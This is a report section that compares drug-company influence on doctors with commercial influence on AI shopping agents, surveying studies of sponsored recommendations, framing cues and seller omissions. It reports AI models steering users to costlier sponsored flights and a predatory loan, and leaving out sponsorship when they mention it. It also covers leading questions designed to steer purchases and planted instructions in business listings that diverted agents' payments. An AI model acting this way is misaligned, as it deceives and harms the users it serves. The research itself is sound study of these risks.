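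*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines when competition between platforms leaves users better off. In its model, a user's own agent collects one recommendation from each of several platforms and picks among them. Platforms can exaggerate how well their products fit the user, and the agent learns how well a product really fits only if the user consumes it.

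If the agent keeps no record of past exaggeration, the model has an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit. The claims then carry no information, the agent picks at random, and the user gets an average product. With a record, the agent notes how far each platform's past claims exceeded reality and subtracts that amount from its next claim. Zheng and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case, which in slightly simplified form is:

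benefit over staying with one platform ≥ G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

G is what the user would gain from comparing platforms if all of them were honest. There are n platforms and T purchases, and Ψ is what the user loses while the agent learns how much one platform exaggerates. The last term grows with δ, the amount by which a platform's exaggeration can change over time, and shrinks with ν, the randomness in the agent's choices, though more randomness can also reduce G. The agent learns to correct for a platform that always exaggerates by the same amount, so that platform does little lasting harm, but one that keeps changing how much it exaggerates can go on misleading the agent.

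Users can lose a lot of value while learning which platform is best. In one example from the paper, a user's original platform offers products of constant value, one new platform offers perfect products, and all the other new platforms offer worthless products but claim they are perfect. With 20 platforms and an original value of 0.5 out of 1, the user would average at most 0.15 over the first ten purchases, less than if they had stayed with the original platform. In tests built on Amazon data, the records helped to correct exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform.

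Commissions are a harder problem than the one in this model. A user who was promised a quiet vacuum cleaner learns something about the platform when it turns out to be loud, but a user steered to suitcase B gets a good suitcase and learns nothing about the $20 by using it. To reveal it, the agent's record would need to include the prices of the products it didn't choose. People also rarely buy suitcases, which keeps T small, though operators or consumer groups could pool the experience of many users.

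### Twenty-three models and a flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when an operator tells them about its commissions. A model played the assistant of a flight-booking company. In its standing instructions, the researchers told it that the company earns a commission from certain airlines and suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise their flights. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias toward a particular brand couldn't explain the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

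Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Alibaba's Qwen-3 Next, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These rates include any recommendations a model would have made without the instruction, but there would probably be few of those, because the airlines were random and the sponsored flight was much more expensive. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

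The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to users who seemed disadvantaged. Only eight of the 23 models recommended it to disadvantaged users more than half the time. Letting a model reason before answering widened the gap, mostly because it raised the rate for better-off users by about 18 percentage points.

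In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and whether the commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted a formula like the one above, with separate weights for the user's benefit and the company's, plus a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (user's gain) + γ × (company's commission)

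Here the user's gain is negative because the sponsored flight costs more. Most models had a high baseline α and responded to the user's finances, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. This may be partly because a model that already picks the sponsor nearly every time has little room to pick it more often. But the result would also make sense if the models were responding to being asked to favour an airline rather than to how much the company would make.

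On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when the user could afford only the cheap one, and 32% of the time when the user could afford neither.

Wu and colleagues also ran trials in which the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted its price 21% of the time on average and its sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which favoured the sponsor least in the first experiment, left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

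The travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* (View from the Wing) objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, and that following instructions is good for safety. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a richer user may well prefer to pay more for a better airline. The second point could explain some of the difference between rich and poor users, although sponsorship was assigned at random, so the more expensive airline was not reliably the better one. The first point is correct, and it limits what the experiment can show about ChatGPT or Gemini as people actually use them. The result is still just as important for commissions, because a commission would influence the model through an instruction from the operator.

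All the developers just named have released newer models since the experiment. The models tested differed greatly from one another, so their successors may not behave the same way.

### Sales messages, roles and questions

Wu and colleagues measured what a model recommends, while *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) measured whether a traveller is more likely to accept a recommendation written to earn commission. One model, tasked with maximising commission, played an online travel agency and wrote each traveller a message about a package of flights and hotels. A second model played the traveller, read the message and scored the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula combined those scores with the package's value and price to determine whether the traveller accepted. Liu then repeated the process with the same traveller and package but a plain message giving only the price, commission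 rate and extras.

The sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs when Alibaba's Qwen-14B was the reader. Twelve travellers accepted only with the sales message, and one accepted only with the plain message. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the increase was 3.5 points, or five travellers, and was not statistically significant. A later run with 270 pairs gave a significant increase of about 3 points.

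TourMart uses the same kind of paired comparison as this report's definition of steering. Its 7.69-point effect would be smaller across all travellers, because Liu deliberately chose travellers who were close to the line between accepting and refusing. The comparison also keeps the package fixed, so it misses any steering in which packages the agency recommends. Nor does it isolate the effect of the commission, because it compares a sales message with a bare list of facts, and a warm, detailed message written purely to help the traveller might also have raised acceptance.

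An agent's assigned role may matter as much as the money. In *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied whom a shopping agent worked for and concluded that the role itself biases the agent towards sponsored products. Two experiments described earlier fit this conclusion. The models in Wu and colleagues' study worked for the booking company and often chose a flight at twice the price. In Dylan Liu's booking benchmark, the agents worked for the user, and sponsored labels barely affected them. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the models used, so the comparison is only suggestive.

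A platform can also sway an agent that works for the user. In the simulated marketplaces of *CAVEAT* (2026), the platform puts the products it prefers in sponsored slots near the top, ranks them first by default and gives them badges. All the claims are true, and the agent can re-sort the results. According to Dylan Liu, agents still bought the product that was best for the user far less often under these conditions.

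An operator's interests can also affect a purchase before the agent compares any products, through the questions the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have the same battery life. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better on a feature the agent doesn't ask about. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares about the omitted feature three times as much as comfort will still truthfully answer "comfort", and the agent will recommend the more comfortable pair, which is the wrong one for that user. Nothing in the conversation looks dishonest, and the recommendation follows from the answer.

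Li tested this in 40 simulated cases. One model asked the question, and a separate process, which had no information about sponsorship, chose the product. With a neutral question, the process chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li told the questioning model that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that the model should remain helpful, none of the choices changed. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product's share rose to 70%. Twelve users got a worse product than they would have with the neutral question, and none got a better one.

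The mild instruction, which is closer to Wu and colleagues' suggestion, had no effect in Li's study. Li used a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, but the difference in task may matter more. The model in Wu and colleagues' study could favour the sponsor just by naming its flight, while Li's would have had to invent a misleading question on its own.

These studies all use simulated buyers, but in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When an AI model actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search engine. Part of that difference could come from talking to an assistant at all rather than from the promotion. Li notes that the share who kept their book when offered a dollar instead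 did not fall significantly, so the readers didn't clearly lose out. But an e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may not know how much they would have liked the one they didn't pick.

### What carries over from doctors

These experiments support the central prediction that a seller's payment can change what an intermediary recommends without creating any sense of obligation. A model that recommends a sponsored flight is following an instruction. The effect can also be much larger than it is with doctors. One more payment to a doctor raised prescribing of the drug by about 4–6%, while a mild instruction led most of Wu and colleagues' models to choose a flight at double the price more often than not. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an operator's instruction is more like a hospital's rules on prescribing than a lunch bought by a drug company.

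The prediction that larger fees have larger effects should hold for the operator, which has more reason to tell the model to favour a partner when the commission is larger. It holds less clearly for the model, whose choices didn't consistently follow the commission rate. A regulator that capped commissions would therefore be relying on the operator to respond, since a model told to favour a partner might do so just as strongly at 1% as at 20%.

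Like doctors, the models held back somewhat when the cost mattered more to the person paying. They recommended the expensive flight less often to users who seemed poor or couldn't afford it. This protected those users only partly and left better-off users more exposed.

A model that did not disclose sponsorship had the commission written in its instructions and could have mentioned it, unlike a doctor who sincerely denies being influenced. In principle, this makes the problem easier to fix, because an auditor with access to the instructions could see the source of the influence directly, while nobody can directly observe a doctor's gratitude.

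Wu and colleagues, TourMart and Li all put the commercial interest in a prompt. An operator could instead train its model to produce answers that lead to completed sales. If partner products sell more easily through the operator's checkout, the model could learn to favour them without anyone writing an instruction. This would resemble self-serving bias in doctors, and it would be harder to audit than a prompt. The risk is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

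### Measuring steering in real products

Nobody appears to have measured how much commissions steer the agents that people actually use, and Yao Liu argues that nobody currently can. Part of the problem is how researchers access the models. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from the major AI companies, observes that most research sends its own questions to models through a programming interface instead of using the apps that consumers see. Those tests miss the operator's standing instructions, where a commission would most likely have its effect.

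Even an audit of the real apps would show only what the agent recommends, not what it would have recommended without the money. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the same difficulty with purchases that follow from an earlier suggestion, where an auditor has to estimate what the user would have done without it. The operator could easily find out how the money changes recommendations by running the same requests with and without its commercial instructions. An outsider could instead track how often an agent recommends a seller before and after that seller starts paying. Researchers have studied doctors in much the same way, and in both cases it is uncertain whether the payments caused any change.

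## Framing: the same facts presented so as to change the choice

Sellers that pay no commission and drug companies that buy doctors no lunches can still choose how to describe their products. The wording can change what an intermediary picks even when the facts stay the same. Researchers call this framing, and they have often studied it in doctors by describing one clinical trial in several ways.

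### One trial, several descriptions

In an invented example, a drug lowers the share of patients who have a heart attack within five years from 4% to 3%. A sales representative can accurately describe that result in at least four ways.

| Format | Calculation | What the doctor hears |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | (4% − 3%) ÷ 4% | The drug cuts heart attacks by 25% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 4% − 3% | The drug cuts the risk by one percentage point |
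| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ 0.01 | For every 100 patients who take it, one avoids a heart attack |
| Event-free patients | 100% − 3%, against 100% − 4% | 97% of patients avoid a heart attack instead of 96% |

Bobbio and colleagues (1994), in *Completeness of Reporting Trial Results*, gave 148 general practitioners a questionnaire about a trial in which a drug reduced cardiac events but increased deaths. The questionnaire presented the result in each of these formats, as if each came from a different trial, and the doctors rated how willing they would be to prescribe each drug. Average willingness was 77% for the relative risk reduction, 37% for the event-free percentages, 34% for the number needed to treat and 24% for the absolute risk reduction. When the questionnaire gave the rise in deaths along with the fall in cardiac events, willingness was 23%.

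Only part of that gap is framing in the strict sense. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute risk reduction, so a doctor who has either figure can work out the other. Willingness still differed by ten points between the two formats, though some of that could be chance. The relative figure, however, leaves out how common heart attacks are without the drug. A fall from 40% to 30% is also a 25% reduction, and it helps ten times as many patients. So the doctors learned less about the size of the benefit from the relative figure than from the other formats, and on average they seem to have assumed it was larger than it was.

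Doctors often get the relative figure from medical journals as well as from sales representatives. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* cites a five-year survey of four leading journals by Schwartz and colleagues, in which 68% of papers gave only relative risks in their abstracts and only about half gave the absolute risk anywhere. It also cites a finding by Bucher and colleagues that doctors were more inclined to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs when they saw the results in relative terms. The review is not neutral, since it disputes the usual view of the dangers of high cholesterol, but the journal survey doesn't depend on that argument.

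The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 53-point gap between relative and absolute risk comes from one questionnaire about imaginary prescriptions, and a doctor with a real patient may already know the patient's approximate risk.

If doctors respond to the format because they don't stop to convert one figure into another, an AI agent should do better, since the arithmetic takes almost no computation. It should treat "25%" and "1 in 4" alike. But it can't calculate a baseline that the seller left out.

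### What a sentence is worth in dollars

A *cue* is a piece of presentation that can shift a choice, such as a best-seller claim, a badge or an endorsement. One way to measure a cue's strength is to put it on one of two identical products and count how often the agent picks that product, but this method can't rank the many cues that win nearly every time.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by raising the price of the product with the cue until the agent no longer prefers it. Its measure, the *price-equivalent*, is the extra price at which the agent chooses that product only half the time.

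In each trial, the researchers show a model two product cards with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one card's description has an extra sentence. They tell the model that a customer wants to buy this kind of product and ask which of the two it would recommend, allowing only "Left" or "Right" as an answer. They then repeat the trial after raising the price of the product with the extra sentence by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% or 26%. They use six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 trials for each pair at each price.

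Position needs care, because many models lean towards whichever product they read first. In half the trials the cued product comes first, and each product in a pair carries the cue equally often. That makes four layouts, with six trials in each. Write S(g) for the share of trials in which the model picks the cued product when it costs g per cent more, averaged over the four layouts and all the pairs. Then:

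price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

Balancing cancels a preference for the first card on average, but it can also hide one. A model that always picks the first card will choose the cued product exactly half the time, just like a model with no preference. The small model Llama-3.1-8B picked the first card in about 97% of trials, and Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models.

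They ran the full set of cues on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the main results for headphones, with each price-equivalent converted to dollars for a $130 pair.

| Sentence on the cued product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent | On a $130 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | $1 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | $2 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
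| Number one best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | $28 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | $26 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
| A printed serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | $3 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

Suppose two equally good pairs of headphones cost $130 each, and one listing calls its pair a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. GPT-4o recommends that pair every time. If the seller raises its price to $140, GPT-4o still recommends it more often than not, and recommends the two equally often only when the price reaches about $147. The seller can therefore charge shoppers up to about $17 more and still get most of the recommendations.

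Counting choices only at equal prices would have missed most of this. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the serial number 99% of the time, almost as often as the one described as a best-seller, but it stopped choosing it once it cost about $3 more. Nearly any extra sentence can break the tie when two products are otherwise the same. The best-seller claim was still worth 10.6% against a neutral sentence of about the same length, so its effect didn't come only from the added text.

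The effect of a recommendation also depends on whether the expertise behind it is relevant to the product. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts had an effect of 21.6%, compared with 1.9% when the same sentence named audio experts.

GPT-4o also passed the arithmetic test, showing no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. The audit didn't test relative against absolute risk, so it can't show whether a missing baseline would mislead the model as it seems to have misled the doctors. But GPT-4o strongly preferred positive wording to negative, which is the audit's clearest case of framing. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep the headphones gives the shopper the same information as saying that one in ten returns them, yet the difference in wording was worth $29.

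### Why a high price-equivalent can mislead

At equal price, the positive wording won only 72% of the time, less often than the warning about low stock. Yet its price-equivalent was about fourteen times the warning's, because its share fell very slowly as the price went up.

A price-equivalent depends on two things: how strongly the cue attracts the model, and how much the model cares about price. In a simple version, the log-odds of choosing the cued product are:

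log-odds = pull − sensitivity × g

The log-odds are zero when the model chooses each product half the time, so the price-equivalent is pull ÷ sensitivity. With invented numbers, a cue with a pull of 3 has a price-equivalent of 10% in a model whose sensitivity is 0.3 per percentage point. In a model whose sensitivity is 0.1, the same cue has a price-equivalent of 30%, even though its pull is still 3.

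To separate the two, Buecheler and colleagues also offered each model two products that were identical except for price, with no cue. The second column below shows how often the model picked the more expensive one when it cost 10% more. The other columns are price-equivalents for headphones.

| Model | Picks the dearer twin at +10% | Best-seller, 10,000 customers | Audio experts | Low stock | Keep/return wording |
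|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0 or below | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but this mostly reflects how little price affects its choices. It picks the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time. GPT-4o's figures are more worrying, because it almost never pays extra for an identical product when there is no cue.

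Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the most resistant of the text models, but its 1.8% for the best-seller claim pools six pairs of headphones whose results ranged from 0% to more than 26%, with a median of 10%. When prices were equal, it also picked the product recommended by experts three times out of four. So the endorsement did influence its choices, but a small price difference usually mattered more, which is good for the shopper.

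Jev, from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It stopped favoring a product with an ordinary best-seller claim at a 2% price premium, but kept favoring one with the stronger claim of over 100,000 customers at premiums of up to 15.4%. Its results also depended heavily on how the researchers formatted the product information.

Buecheler and colleagues collected the data between June and September 2026, but the models they tested vary widely in age. GPT-4o, which accounts for the most detailed results, came out in 2024, while the version of Jev dates from September 2026. The percentages are also approximate, since GPT-4o's figure for the best-seller claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% across four equivalent wordings of the shopping request. The order of the four popularity claims stayed the same each time, so the audit is more reliable for ranking cues than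 for measuring the size of their effects.

### Cues as tie-breakers

Shoppers rarely choose between two identical products, and *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used real listings, which differ in price and rating. The researchers' system, ABxLab, alters a shop's web pages before an agent reads them. The agent has two product pages open and must add one product to the cart. In some runs, ABxLab inserts a line under one product's title, such as a claim that the product is a best-seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The researchers tested 17 models that were current in 2025, using 50 pairs of products and ten inserted lines.

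The experiment had three versions. One left the pairs as they were, another used pairs with equal ratings, and the last made the prices equal as well. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a model was to choose a product when that product had the extra line.

| Model | Real differences | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
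| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |

The inserted line affected GPT-5 and o3 far more when the agent had no other basis for choosing. This is similar to the prediction drawn from payments to doctors, that influence should be strongest between close substitutes. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fit that prediction less well, since the line shifted their choices by 30 points or more even when the products really differed.

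Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more easily swayed than people. Averaged over order, rating, price and the inserted line, every model did respond more strongly than the 30 human participants. But much of that difference comes from the models' strong reactions to ratings and prices, which a shopper may well want. When the products kept their real differences, the inserted line shifted the participants' choices by 9.9 points. Nine of the 17 models responded to it less than the participants did, and eight responded more. The 62-point effect for GPT-4o has no human comparison, because no participants were tested with equal ratings and prices.

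Some of the ten lines give an agent a good reason to change its choice. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" was the second most powerful of them, and an agent that takes a free second item is serving its user well. Another line warned that the buyer couldn't return the product. So these averages overstate steering, which in this report excludes changes that follow from the shopper's own interests.

A newer model did much better when the task had a clearly best product. *CAVEAT*, the simulated-shop study from the previous section, also tested each of the platform's tactics separately on GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning. With no tactics in place, the agent made the best purchase in all 60 runs. With promotional wording alone, it did so in 56, a drop that could be due to chance. Sponsored placement alone, which changed what the agent saw first, had a much larger effect, reducing the number to 38.

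Wording can affect what an agent sees, though, by ending the search early. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps per shopping task when pages carried discount and best-seller badges, and 5.9 steps when they didn't. DeepSeek and Claude models also took fewer steps, while the effect on OpenAI's Operator was weaker and not statistically significant. A shorter search doesn't hurt the user unless the badge is on the wrong product, in which case the agent may never reach the better one. A test that puts both products in front of the agent would miss this harm.

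### Agents with a specific request

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave agents a harder task. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest Mexican restaurant or building contractor that met every part of a request. It could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customer's agent through their descriptions, using tactics including boasts about credentials or popularity, alarming remarks about competitors, and text disguised as instructions to the agent.

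Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly stable, though the most forceful planted instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Many of the boasts were also false, which is a separate problem from framing.

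GPT-4.1's result seems to conflict with ABxLab, where one added line moved the same model's choices by 57 points when ratings and prices were equal. The different tasks probably explain most of the discrepancy. An agent looking for a restaurant with outdoor seating and a particular dish can check each candidate against the request, and a boast about awards doesn't help a restaurant meet it. In ABxLab, the agent only had to decide which product was better, and it had little besides the added line to go on. The boasts in *Magentic Marketplace* were also much more extravagant than "This product is a best seller!" and may have looked suspicious. Under either explanation, a shopper who gives the agent detailed requirements gets some protection from empty praise.

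Businesses could exploit the same agents without any special wording, because the agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The leading models didn't show a similar preference for businesses near the top of the search results. Bansal and colleagues warn that in a market like this, a business could gain more by replying faster than by improving its product or its price.

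### What more reasoning changes

Many current models can reason at length before they act, and an operator can usually choose how much. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes models harder to influence. They built an online grocery shop with two products in each of six categories, and sent in 3,600 agents running on six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the same three companies. Half the agents had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high.

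Some agents found one product in each category already selected. Others saw a note that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A control group saw neither. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the promotion would pick the promoted product about half the time.

| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | about 50% | about 50% |
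| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the preselected option and slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction claim, but the results differed greatly between models. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so the preselection no longer had any visible effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning raised agreement with the satisfaction claim from 91% to 99%.

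Halimeh and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning redirects influence from one route to another. More charitably, an agent that reasons more, ignores the preselected box and follows other customers may be separating a weak reason from a better one. The box is little evidence about the tomatoes, while customer satisfaction is sensible to consider when choosing between two kinds for a meal with friends. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because the shop gave the agents no reason to doubt the satisfaction claim and no cheaper alternative to weigh against it.

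Either way, more reasoning will probably protect users most from cues that give no reason and least from cues that look like evidence, so an operator shouldn't assume it will protect them from every cue.

### Does marketing work on AI agents?

The title of an article by Sabbah and Acar (2026), *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, suggests there is little to worry about. They tested eight common online promotions on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence human buyers. Scarcity warnings and strike-through pricing, which shows a higher former price crossed out, had inconsistent or negative effects. Sabbah and Acar add that advanced agents may penalise obvious marketing rather than ignore it.

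Much of this agrees with the studies that describe agents as easy to influence. Ratings also shifted the choices of ABxLab's models by up to 81 points. In the price-equivalent audit, low stock was worth less than 2% to every model in the table, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scarce product only 19% of the time at equal price. Cherep and colleagues found that scarcity lines changed the average model's choices when ratings and prices were equal, but GPT-4o's results show how a cue worth only $2 can have that effect.

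The rest of the conflict comes from asking different questions. A marketer wants to know whether a promotion will raise sales across all the agents that visit a shop, and most promotions don't, because models react differently. The wording about keeping and returning headphones was worth $29 on GPT-4o and nothing on Llama-3.3-70B. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) likewise found that the weight agents give to price, ratings and reviews varies widely between models. But a shopper uses one agent at a time, and if a phrase works on that agent, another model's resistance to it doesn't help them. A tactic that disappoints on average can still be very profitable against one popular model.

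It is harder to say how much of this susceptibility is a mistake. If 10,000 people really have bought the same headphones, any serious faults are more likely to have become known, so a careful human shopper might pay a little extra for them. Expert recommendations can also be informative. Buecheler and colleagues accept that the price-equivalent of such cues combines the value of the information with the effect of its presentation.

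Even so, $17 looks like too much for the best-seller line in their experiment, because both headphones in a pair already had the same rating from the same number of customers. In their sample prompt that number was 4,400, so the shopper had good evidence that many people had bought and liked each product. The best-seller line added some evidence, but probably not enough to be worth 13% of the price. The wording about keeping and returning is easier to judge because it added no information.

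Shoppers can change how an agent responds to a cue by telling it what they think of the cue. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of an expert endorsement almost disappeared. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models treated the preference as close to an absolute rule, following the endorsement nearly every time and giving much less weight to price and rating. A shopper who tells an agent that they highly value expert reviews may therefore make the agent much easier to sell to.

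## Unequal information about the product: what sellers say, omit and exaggerate

In the headphone experiment, both listings gave the model the same price, rating and specifications, and only the sales line differed. Real listings also differ in which facts they include and whether their claims are true. A drug company has the full results of its trials, and a suitcase maker knows how many customers have returned suitcases with broken wheels. Doctors and AI agents learn much of what they know about a product from the company that sells it, which benefits from describing it favourably.

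Economists call this asymmetric information. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that it can hurt good sellers as well as buyers. Suppose half of all suitcases are sturdy and worth $150 to a buyer, and half are flimsy and worth $50. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $100. If a sturdy suitcase costs $110 to make, its maker loses money and stops selling it, which leaves only the flimsy ones. Buyers can't rely on descriptions to tell the two apart, because the makers of flimsy suitcases can also call them sturdy.

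### What drug representatives told doctors

*The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (Ziegler, Lew and Singer, 1995) analysed 13 presentations at a university teaching hospital. A statement counted as inaccurate if it contradicted the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard drug handbook, or material that the representative quoted or handed out. Of 106 statements, 12 (11%) were inaccurate, and all 12 favoured the promoted drug.

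The total behind that 11% includes 15 statements about competitors' drugs, all accurate and none favourable. Of the 51 favourable statements the representatives made about their own drugs, 12 were wrong, or nearly one in four.

Of 27 doctors who attended the presentations and answered a survey, only seven recalled hearing any false statement. Some of the others may have attended only presentations that contained none, so this isn't an exact detection rate. The study is also small and old, but the review *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* covers similar studies from Finland, Australia, the Netherlands and France, in which the errors also consistently favoured the promoted product.

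Omissions were far more common than false statements. In a study led by Barbara Mintzes, 255 family doctors in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse filled out a questionnaire after each sales visit, covering 1,692 promotions in 2009 and 2010. *Doctors not informed of harmful effects of medicines during sales visits* (Angel, 2013) reports that in 59% of the promotions, representatives mentioned neither side effects nor patients who should avoid the drug, although the law in all three countries requires information on harm. Representatives mentioned serious risks in only 6% of promotions. Yet *Pharma reps rarely mention drug hazards* (2013) reports that 45% of the visits concerned drugs that carry the American regulator's strongest warning, or 57% if Canada's equivalent warning is included.

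Doctors in Toulouse heard about harms more often than doctors in North America did, which the researchers thought might reflect stricter French rules. In the two Canadian cities, representatives also brought up unapproved uses in 13% of visits, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*.

These figures depend on what doctors remembered, and only 36% of the eligible doctors whom the researchers contacted took part. Some representatives probably gave warnings that the doctors had forgotten when they filled in the questionnaire. But a warning forgotten that quickly won't protect many patients, and the same doctors said they were likely to start prescribing the drugs.

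Doctors can also be wrong about where their beliefs came from. In 1982, Avorn, Chen and Hartley asked primary care doctors about two kinds of drug for which the advertising and the research disagreed: propoxyphene, a painkiller sold as Darvon, and cerebral vasodilators, which widen blood vessels in the brain. Even doctors who said that advertisements and salespeople had little influence on them held beliefs that matched the advertising and not the research (Soumerai and Avorn, 1984, *Efficacy and Cost-containment in Hospital Pharmacotherapy*).

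This method infers the source of a doctor's belief from its content, so it doesn't rely on doctors' own accounts of what influenced them. It can't prove the source for any one doctor, who might think well of Darvon because a colleague praised it or because patients felt better. But the colleague may have been repeating a representative, in which case the seller's claim reached the doctor through someone with no obvious reason to exaggerate.

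### Do sales visits teach doctors anything?

An incomplete account of a drug can still be better than none, and some evidence suggests that doctors learn useful things from sales representatives. ASHEcon's *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Advertising and Consumer Information*, a summary of a conference session, reports Shapiro's finding that sales visits modestly increased the use of drugs, mostly for approved purposes. In a study of statins by Huang and co-authors (2019), visits reduced prescriptions for patients who shouldn't take the drug.

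Lawler and Skira (2022) found that sales visits to doctors for Chantix, a stop-smoking drug, increased after the American regulator removed a strong warning from its label. The company was probably spreading the news, which was true and useful. But a company benefits from publicising the removal of a warning and has little reason to publicise a new one, so this is weak evidence that sales visits inform doctors in general.

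Marquardt and Ryan (2024), in *The Role of Information in Pharmaceutical Advertising*, tried to separate informing from other kinds of persuasion. In their model, a doctor's inclination to prescribe a drug is:

inclination = direct effect of the visit + believed quality − caution × uncertainty

The direct effect covers whatever has nothing to do with learning, such as loyalty to the brand. Learning works through the other two terms. A visit reduces the doctor's uncertainty and also moves the doctor's belief about quality towards the representative's message:

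new belief = old belief + w × (message − old belief)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it is larger for doctors who are less certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug deserves 7 out of 10, the representative conveys this accurately, and two doctors each rate it 5. The one who has hardly used it might have a weight of 0.8 and raise the rating to 6.6, while the one with years of experience might have a weight of 0.2 and raise it only to 5.4. A doctor who already overrates the drug at 9 should lower the rating.

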